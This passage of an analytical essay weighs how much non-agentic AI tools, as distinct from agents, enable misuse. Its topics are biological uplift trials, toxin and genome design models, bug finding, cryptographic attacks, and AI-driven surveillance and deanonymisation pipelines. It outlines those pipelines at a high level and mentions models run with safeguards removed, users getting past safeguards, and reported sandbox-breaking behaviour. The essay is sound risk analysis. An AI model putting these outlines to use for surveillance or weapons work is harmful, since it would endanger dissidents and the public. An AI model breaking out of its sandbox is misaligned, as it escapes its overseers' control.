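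The bias comes from the owner, so this is misuse rather than misalignment, although users would experience it much like a deceptive AI. They might even be easier to fool, because they had good reason to believe that the predictor itself had no agenda. Outsiders could compare its forecasts with what later happened. This would work well for tomorrow's weather or next month's sales, but badly for a question such as whether a proposed law will weaken democracy over 20 years, because the answer would come too late to expose the owner.

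## Weapons and attacks that need only information or designs

Whether building tools first would increase misuse depends on how much harm people can do with answers alone. A tool can explain a technique, predict a property or propose a design, but someone still has to grow the virus or break into the network. That work ranges from slight to enormous, depending on the weapon. Researchers have studied it most closely in biology, where AI systems do far better on tests than their users do in laboratories.

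### Uplift as a difference

Uplift compares two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the AI) − P(success without it)

An AI that explains a method perfectly gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same explanation in a textbook. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore compares its models with the internet, the alternative that people can reach most easily.

Comparing language models with the internet gives an estimate of how much danger they have collectively added. Compared with existing models and agents, most new tools would add less danger than that.

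A harmful project has roughly five parts: knowledge, design, materials, hands-on skill and delivery. A tool can supply much of the knowledge and some of the design. It can describe a skill or help to plan a delivery, but it cannot practise the one or carry out the other. If a project needs all five parts, and they are independent, the chance of success is their product:

P(success) = knowledge × design × materials × skill × delivery

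Suppose a small group has chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5 of managing the five parts, in that order. Its overall chance is 1 in 4,000. If an AI increases the chance of getting the knowledge right from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall chance rises to 1 in 1,000. That makes the group four times as likely to succeed, but adds only 0.075 percentage points to its chance. Reports of uplift often give only the ratio, which can make a small change sound large.

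### From test scores to the laboratory

In 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model at the time outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. Models have improved since. Experts average about 0.22 on the test, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September 2026, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model.

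These scores do not measure uplift, because the test does not compare people who have the AI with people who lack it. A novice might not know what to ask or might miss a wrong answer, and an expert might already know the right one. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

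Zhang and colleagues made the missing comparison for work done on a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight collections, including the VCT. Some had only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models of mid-2025, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 0.28, slightly above the experts, while novices without it scored 0.05.

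The uplift disappeared on one long virology problem, where novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58. Everyone working on that problem had received the published paper describing the central method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage, although an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If they are right, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, and someone with a knowledgeable friend would gain less from it.

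Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Using the models better could therefore raise uplift even if the models did not improve. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. At least some of the questions contained nothing openly hazardous for a safeguard to block, which weakens this as evidence that the safeguards failed.

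A written plan is closer to an attack than a set of answers is. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 contractors. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections.

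With so few people in each group, one or two unusually able participants could change the result, and a plan that impresses a grader may still fail in practice. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for those protections. Experts who probed the model saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

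Later models make fewer of these errors. *Section 2*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those using the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The improvement may matter more than it seems to, because a modest fall in the average number of failures can mean a large rise in the chance of success. If failures were independent and random, following a Poisson distribution, the chance of a protocol with no failures would have risen from about 0.14 to 1.4 per cent. Real failures probably cluster around the hardest steps, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

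The most realistic public evidence comes from a trial in a physical laboratory by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked on their own on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

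The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI helped more with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21.

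Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it.

Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used the AI more did no better in cell culture than those who used it less. Over the weeks, the AI users became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

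The trial was too small to show that AI gives novices no important help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old.

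Zhang's participants gained much more from AI than Hong's did, even though both groups used models from mid-2025. The most likely explanation is that knowledge was the main obstacle in Zhang's study but only one of several in Hong's. This supports treating the parts of a harmful project separately. It also means scores on knowledge tests can rise a lot before anyone becomes much more dangerous.

### Help for people who are already skilled

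A state laboratory or a well-funded group may already have the materials and the skill. Anthropic therefore uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, but judges that it has not crossed CB-2.

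That judgement relies heavily on experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights that few people in the world could offer. The model rarely produced new ideas, presented some guesses as figures and got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, which suggests that its help is most reliable for users who already have expertise and so need it least.

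An exercise on a defensive problem was more favourable to the model. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The AI seems to have made up for much of the generalists' lack of specialist training here.

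Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did somewhat better in a similar exercise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the graders' estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce equally good reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would change its mind.

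An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reached the same conclusion about the earlier model and raised similar doubts about the method. It noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The opinion of a few specialists is reasonable evidence when a model is clearly weak, but it becomes less useful as the model approaches the threshold.

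Anthropic has become less confident that its models provide little help with dangerous biological research. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, though it judged the model to be still below CB-2. According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic wrote in a later report that its 2025 models were well below the point of meaningfully helping sophisticated users with such research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for current models. The best-supported view in late 2026 is that AI saves skilled people time but does not replace the best of them.

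### Models that design molecules and genomes

Specialised design models are the clearest examples of dangerous tools without agency. They take a description or a set of examples and return a molecule, protein or genome. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported an experiment with software that his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used to find new medicines. The software normally penalised predicted toxicity, and the team changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents.

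The aim of finding toxic molecules came from the people who chose what the software would reward. The software searched for high scores just as it did when designing medicines. The experiment showed only that such a tool can produce candidate molecules with few resources. The team made none of them, and a high predicted toxicity does not guarantee that a substance would work as a weapon or that anyone could make it.

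In 2025 a team led by Samuel King and Brian Hie, at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This is a much stronger result than a list of predictions, but the team based the designs on a very small and well-understood virus, and skilled people chose, built and tested the candidates. The same approach might help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics.

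General-purpose models can now do some of this design work. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.1 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, without being told what they meant, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. It beat at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants at design and nine-tenths at prediction. According to the outside review of Anthropic's assessment, the people had perhaps 2 to 10 times as many resources, so the test may understate the model's ability. In another test, the model used its general knowledge to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and it outperformed a specialised protein model. Anthropic considers both skills necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous biological agents.

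In early 2025, a survey by the research group Epoch AI found that only about 3 per cent of some 370 specialised biological models had any safeguards. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, which makes dangerous designs harder to produce and does not affect work on bacteria. This protection is not permanent, because anyone who has a model's files can train it further on any data.

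Companies have put more effort into protecting general models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a life-sciences model that reached the company's High threshold for biological and chemical risk but not its Critical one. Anthropic's widely available Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model. But guardrails cannot always detect dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. Research on how the venom works could help a doctor or a poisoner, and a skilled wrongdoer would present it as medical research.

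The specialised and general models increasingly work together. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests in which AI agents design proteins with biological tools, train such tools and write code for laboratory robots. Users therefore no longer need to know how to run a design model. The robots matter more in the long run, because they could supply some of the hands-on skill that Hong's participants lacked.

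### Finding a flaw and breaking in

Cyberattacks need no cells or chemicals, so the boundary between what a tool can do and what requires an agent falls in a different place. A tool can read a program's code and report its flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published flaws, up from 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The model may have learned about some of these during training, so results on unknown flaws are more informative. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that the new model found flaws at roughly twice the previous version's rate.

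Mozilla fixes the flaws that AI tools find in Firefox, but an attacker could use the same flaws to break into it. A tool might also write the program that exploits a flaw, so a person would only have to run it. A flaw-finding tool could therefore help an attacker much more than a biology tool could, because so little work is left once the tool has answered.

A successful intrusion usually takes many more steps. The attacker has to get in, learn what the network contains, reach the valuable machines, react to defenders and take the data out. A person could ask a tool for advice at every step but would still have to carry out each one. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, for data theft and extortion, a case included in The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Later that year a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese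 state also used Claude Code in cyberattacks. Bengio raised the second case in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and said that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown much faster than the ability to detect and block such attacks.

Neither case shows that the attackers needed an agent to succeed. Skilled teams broke into networks long before AI, and a tool that answers questions would make them faster. An agent's advantage is scale, because it can pursue many victims at once without a skilled person directing every action. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's judgement that even Mythos 5.2, a leading model, cannot yet run cyber operations entirely by itself while inventing new methods of attack and adapting to stay inside a network.

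### A weakness in cryptography

In some cases the information itself is dangerous. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which protect against quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Neither company named the affected algorithms or published its methods.

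OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government took the findings seriously even though they existed only on paper. The companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings and brought forward their switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The agency had also asked the companies to suspend the research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

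In a public example of such a finding from earlier in the year, researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). They also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

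The AI worked much like an agent during those 60 hours, but its result was mathematics that a person could read, copy and use. A capable enough tool could in principle produce the same result by answering a series of questions. Withholding agency from the AI would therefore give little protection once the answer existed.

Some of these answers are also easy to check. Someone who steals a complete cryptographic attack may need only a computer and a few hours to find out whether it works, whereas testing a stolen virus design may require a laboratory. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can test an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. More subtle improvements, such as the result on AES, are harder to confirm.

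Someone with a perfect attack on a cipher would still have to obtain the encrypted messages and might need a great deal of computing power to read them. But many spies and criminals already have access to messages they cannot read, and for them the main obstacle would be working out the mathematics of the attack.

### Materials, skill and the balance of defence

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that tools make biological attacks much likelier, because knowledge is only one obstacle and most would-be attackers would fail at another. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, contrasts such attacks with cyberattacks in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Cyberattacks are common and many different people carry them out, whereas biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare because an attacker must also get the materials,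 make the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Companies leave flaws in software partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features sell better than repairs, and AI makes repairs cheaper. It could also give a hospital or small business the constant monitoring it cannot afford today, and could eventually help prove that important programs contain no flaws of a given type. Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner and have a temporary advantage. The cryptography findings fit the idea of a temporary advantage, since replacements exist but organisations need time to install them.

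Barak is less sure about biology. Of the weapons that need physical materials, biological ones may depend most on information, because many potential attackers could already get the materials and equipment. Better detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would all help, but someone has to build or run them. He sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for this work, and does not expect refusals to work indefinitely as freely available models improve.

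The trials support part of the sceptical view. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But it attributed this largely to how little the evaluations could reveal, and considered Anthropic's extra precautions for Claude Opus 4 largely justified. Hong's later laboratory trial supplied some of the missing evidence and suggests that any benefit to novices from mid-2025 models was modest.

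The argument about bottlenecks is weaker for people who have already overcome them. A state programme might have a 90 per cent chance of managing each of knowledge, materials, skill and delivery, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a design that works. A tool that raises the chance of finding a design to 30 per cent raises the overall chance of success from about 7 to 20 per cent. The overall chance grows by a smaller factor than for the amateurs in the earlier example, but by far more percentage points. Anthropic's article on biology safeguards cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Not all of them would want a new weapon, and a government has more to fear from retaliation than a terrorist does.

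Uplift per attempt also leaves out the number of attempts. If 100 groups try to make a weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this rises to 13 per cent. If twice as many groups also try because the AI's explanations sound confident, it rises to 24 per cent. No trial has measured how AI changes the number of attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

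The need for materials and skill therefore remains the strongest reason to doubt that tools will soon make novices capable of biological attacks. It offers much less reassurance about experts, and almost none about cryptography.

### Where a tool is enough

The cases differ mainly in how much work remains once someone has the answer.

| Harmful project | What a tool can provide | What the attacker still needs | Role of the tool |
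|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a cipher | The mathematical method | Encrypted data and computing power | Suffices for the discovery |
| Exploiting a software flaw | The flaw and perhaps the code to exploit it | Access to a vulnerable system | Often suffices |
| Making a known biological weapon | Explanations and troubleshooting | Materials, practical skill and delivery | Helps, modestly so far for novices |
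| Developing a new chemical or biological weapon | Candidate designs and predictions | Testing, production and delivery | Helps, especially experts |
| Breaking into many networks at once with a small team | Advice at each step | Thousands of timely actions | Does not suffice without an agent |

Which category an attack falls into depends on the attacker. An intelligence service with hundreds of skilled hackers can carry out a large campaign with non-agentic tools, while a lone criminal would need an AI agent. The category may also change as laboratories automate. If a company will make and test whatever a customer designs, the customer needs much less practical skill, and the company's screening of orders becomes one of the main defences.

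## Surveillance with AI that only reads and classifies

Mass surveillance consists mostly of reading. A government that wants to know who is organising protests must search an enormous number of messages, calls and images for the few that matter. An AI tool can do this without planning or acting in the world, so withholding AI agents would do little to prevent mass surveillance.

### From a message to a name on a list

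Suppose someone uses an anonymous account to send a voice message inviting friends to a demonstration. A surveillance system could get from the recording to the sender's name in five steps:

1. **Collecting.** A phone company, platform or data broker hands over the recording along with everyone else's.
2. **Transcribing.** A speech model turns the recording into text, and a translation model puts it into the analysts' language.
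3. **Linking.** Another model estimates the probability that the account belongs to the same person as a second account, which carries a real name.
4. **Classifying.** A language model sorts the message into a category, such as "organising a protest".
5. **Flagging.** If the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold, a program adds the sender to a list for an official to examine.

The AI only answers questions in this process, and ordinary software moves each answer to the next step.

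Surveillance data is often easy to collect. WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state* (2026) describes cameras, sold to American police forces and schools, that use AI to pick out and track people. A researcher working with the news outlet 404 Media found at least 60 of them open to anyone on the internet. Governments can also buy data. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) points out that logging in to a delivery service just once with an anonymous X account may link that account to the user's name and address, and that US federal agencies can legally buy such records.

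Intelligence agencies probably use AI for the later steps too. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that British agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the AI can likely map relationships and predict people's movements. These claims are tentative because the agencies do almost all of this in secret.

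### The cost of reading everything

Analysts' time used to limit how much a government could read. If ten million people in a country each sent 100 messages a day, they would send a billion in total. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would get through 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Reading them all would take about 174,000 analysts, or one for every 58 people.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each message has 30 tokens, the country produces 30 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens,

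30,000 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $3,000 a day

That is about $1.1 million a year, or 11 cents per person. Prices differ greatly between models, but even at the higher ones the total per person is small. At $1 per million tokens the bill is $30,000 a day, and at $10 it is $300,000, or about $11 per person per year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, and a government can avoid per-token prices by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

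The sum leaves out several costs:

- Collecting and storing the messages, transcribing calls and linking accounts all cost extra.
- The model needs instructions. If software sent 270 tokens of instructions with every message, the bill would be ten times as high, although it could save money by sending many messages together.
- A message such as "same place at six" means nothing by itself, so the model may have to read the conversation around it.
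- People have to deal with the flags.

Reviewing flagged messages could easily become the largest expense. If the model wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, it would produce a million false flags a day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 10,000 analysts. The government could instead have a better model reread every flagged message with 3,000 tokens of context, which would cost another $3,000 a day at $1 per million tokens. If that model dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags, about 100 analysts could handle the rest. These error rates are invented, but they show why a country might no longer need thousands of analysts, even if it still wanted a person to make the final decision.

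### Naming anonymous authors

Of the five steps, linking once depended most on skilled investigators, who could spend hours identifying the person behind one account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using a procedure they describe as non-agentic. A language model summarises what an account's posts reveal about its owner, such as their job, city and interests. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, which lets software find the 100 most similar profiles in a large collection. A language model then picks the most likely match or declines to choose, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score. The user sets the minimum score for accepting a match.

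In the main test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on the forum Hacker News, after removing names and links. When the threshold was set so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct, the procedure found 45.1 per cent of the people, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method. But these people had publicly linked their two accounts, so they had probably been less careful than a dissident would be. In a harder test, the models tried to match users of different Reddit film forums using only their opinions of films, and found only 2.8 per cent at the same accuracy. People who wrote more were much easier to find. With 90 per cent of answers correct, the procedure identified 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

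Lermen and colleagues also built an agent that searched the web by itself. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at $1 to $4 per profile. Running it on ten million people would cost $10 million to $40 million. The agent's main advantage is that it can look for candidates anywhere, whereas the non-agentic procedure needs a collection of profiles to search. A stalker may not have such a collection, but a government usually has registers of its citizens and can demand records from companies.

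Language models add most to surveillance when the evidence is ordinary writing. Older software can already exploit film ratings, because they come as tables of numbers. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that a classical matching method could identify 56.0 per cent of people from a handful of ratings, compared with 79.2 per cent for AI agents.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much web search helps models identify people from interviews. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people and asked models to name the person. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people without search, from what they had learned in training. The best systems with search identified about 48 per cent. Removing the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that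 models had already solved, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3 per cent after the names were removed.

All these people had publicised themselves on Reddit, so the figures are a poor guide to an ordinary person's risk. Wen and Li also tried 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, but could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 per cent. The true share may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic can check the answers.

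*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports a test in which a model had to pick the author of a scientific paper from five candidates, using only the title and abstract. The model was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for 20 graduate researchers. This result is weaker than it looks, because random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The model did about twice as well as chance, and the researchers did worse than chance. When the other candidates worked on the most similar topics, the model's shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author 51 per cent of the time, while random shortlists of that length would include the author 56 per cent of the time. The model seems to have recognised each author's subject more than any personal way of thinking.

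### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that identifying people can strengthen a government's control over them, though it is not enough by itself, comes from facial recognition, which only classifies images. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of government purchases. They found about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

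Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. A simple comparison between places would therefore be misleading, because those with the most AI also tended to have the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and no official can choose it. Leaving out the control variables, their equation was

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

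Here "weather" measures how much the weather favours unrest, and "AI" is the amount of AI that local police had bought by the previous quarter. If the technology suppresses unrest, c should be negative, because the same weather would lead to less unrest where police have more AI.

The estimate of c was negative. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a typical difference between places and periods, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras halved it. Cameras alone had no such effect, which fits the idea that footage is of little use until someone or something can review it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

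The study is careful, but the evidence is not conclusive. The main estimate was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of four versions, and police departments that bought a lot of AI may have differed from others in ways that the controls did not capture. Beraja and colleagues also caution against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### What officials have asked language models to do

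Most of the public evidence on language models concerns plans rather than results. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably based in China, whose users wanted ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool would read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, find calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who, later that year, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a request to design a system that would download posts and videos by "key persons", analyse them and send out alerts. In response, ChatGPT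 gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm that any government had used the first two tools. It sees only what people do with its own products, and the users often wanted to run the surveillance itself on a different model. The code in the first case most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with open weights, and refusals by a leading company would not have stopped the users from having that model read posts.

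This also limits how much danger faster progress on tools would add. If a small, old model can already sort messages into rough categories, a better one helps little with that task. A better model would help more where current models do badly. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring. Companies have little reason to improve their models in these languages, so the Chinese state is itself supporting models for them, with the stated aim of monitoring and controlling communication in those languages.

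Ryan and colleagues also report that AI systems in China now scan huge amounts of online material and delete banned posts within seconds. Large companies such as Tencent and Baidu sell these systems to smaller ones, which makes it cheaper for the smaller companies to obey the law. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still rely on people for cultural and political judgement. Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce that reliance.

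### Watching and acting

Deleting a post takes hardly any agency. A classifier scores the post, and a fixed rule deletes it if the score is too high. A government could freeze a bank account or refuse to sell someone a train ticket in the same way. Avoiding AI agents therefore does little to protect people from punishments that a computer can impose.

Arresting and imprisoning a suspect still requires people to find, hold, prosecute and guard them, and any of those people might refuse. According to Ryan and colleagues, Beijing is encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, but a court must still adopt a recommendation and officers must enforce it.

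AI that only reads and classifies can make a small police force much more effective. Suppose 1,000 of a country's ten million people are organising protests, and police can visit 1,000 homes a day. If they chose homes at random, they would find one organiser every ten days. If they worked from an AI-generated list on which one name in ten was correct, they would find 100 a day. Real police have informers and do better than chance, so the advantage would be smaller than this thousandfold difference. Police using the list would also visit 900 people a day who were not organisers.

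Surveillance can also change behaviour without a police visit, because people who believe someone is reading their messages may stop writing what they think. It helps a ruler most when a few arrests are enough to frighten everyone else, and much less against a crowd of 100,000 people who know the police can identify them and have come anyway.

Some forms of control need agents. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that post for months, win the trust of local activists and get into their private groups. A tool could draft each message, but a person would have to run every account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that groups misusing AI typically combine it with older means such as websites and social media accounts. It may therefore be hard to sort real campaigns into those that use tools and those that use agents.

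### Errors, encryption and law

A system that works well when every target is in the database may fail when targets are rare. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of identifications that are correct:

correct share = pt / (pt + pw + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the proportion of people searched for who have a match in the database. Among those people, t is the rate of correct matches and w is the rate of wrong ones. Among people who have no match, f is the rate of false matches. Suppose t is 50 per cent, w is 5 per cent and f is 1 per cent. If everyone searched for has a match, 91 per cent of identifications are correct. That falls to 32 per cent if one person in 100 has a match, and to 0.5 per cent if one in 10,000 does.

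An operator can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even when only one person in 10,000 has a match, their method could find 9 per cent of those people with 90 per cent of its answers correct. That would require a false match rate of about one in a million. Their test included only 5,000 people without a match, too few to establish a rate that low even with no false matches.

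A classifier's errors limit surveillance only where the government cares about them. Police who must justify each arrest to a judge need people to check what the classifier flags. A dictatorship may tolerate many mistakes, and fear of wrongful arrest may even discourage dissent.

End-to-end encryption blocks the first step for message content, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. Public posts, location records and data about who contacted whom remain available. Officials who want the content must seize or hack a phone, or get someone into the conversation. Ball's AI personas would make infiltration much cheaper, so keeping capable AI agents from governments would protect encrypted groups more than it would protect people who post publicly.

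Laws can limit surveillance by restricting either the collection of data or its use. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026) argues for restricting collection, on behalf of the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group. The state's senate has passed a privacy bill intended to keep companies' stores of personal data from federal authorities. Rules on use are often weaker. A companion report by Privacy International finds that British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance law, has serious gaps. A company can try to set limits by contract, but the Pentagon refused when Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

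The same tools could help people watch the government. Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that officials could not hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it among huge numbers of documents. A monitor could also inspect more secrets than a human inspector, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. Barak wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models for this purpose. But inspectors need access to the documents as well as a model. A government can demand citizens' data by law, whereas citizens usually have to ask for the government's. Spreading tools equally would therefore still favour the state unless the law also required it to open its records.

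### Surveillance as a defence against misuse

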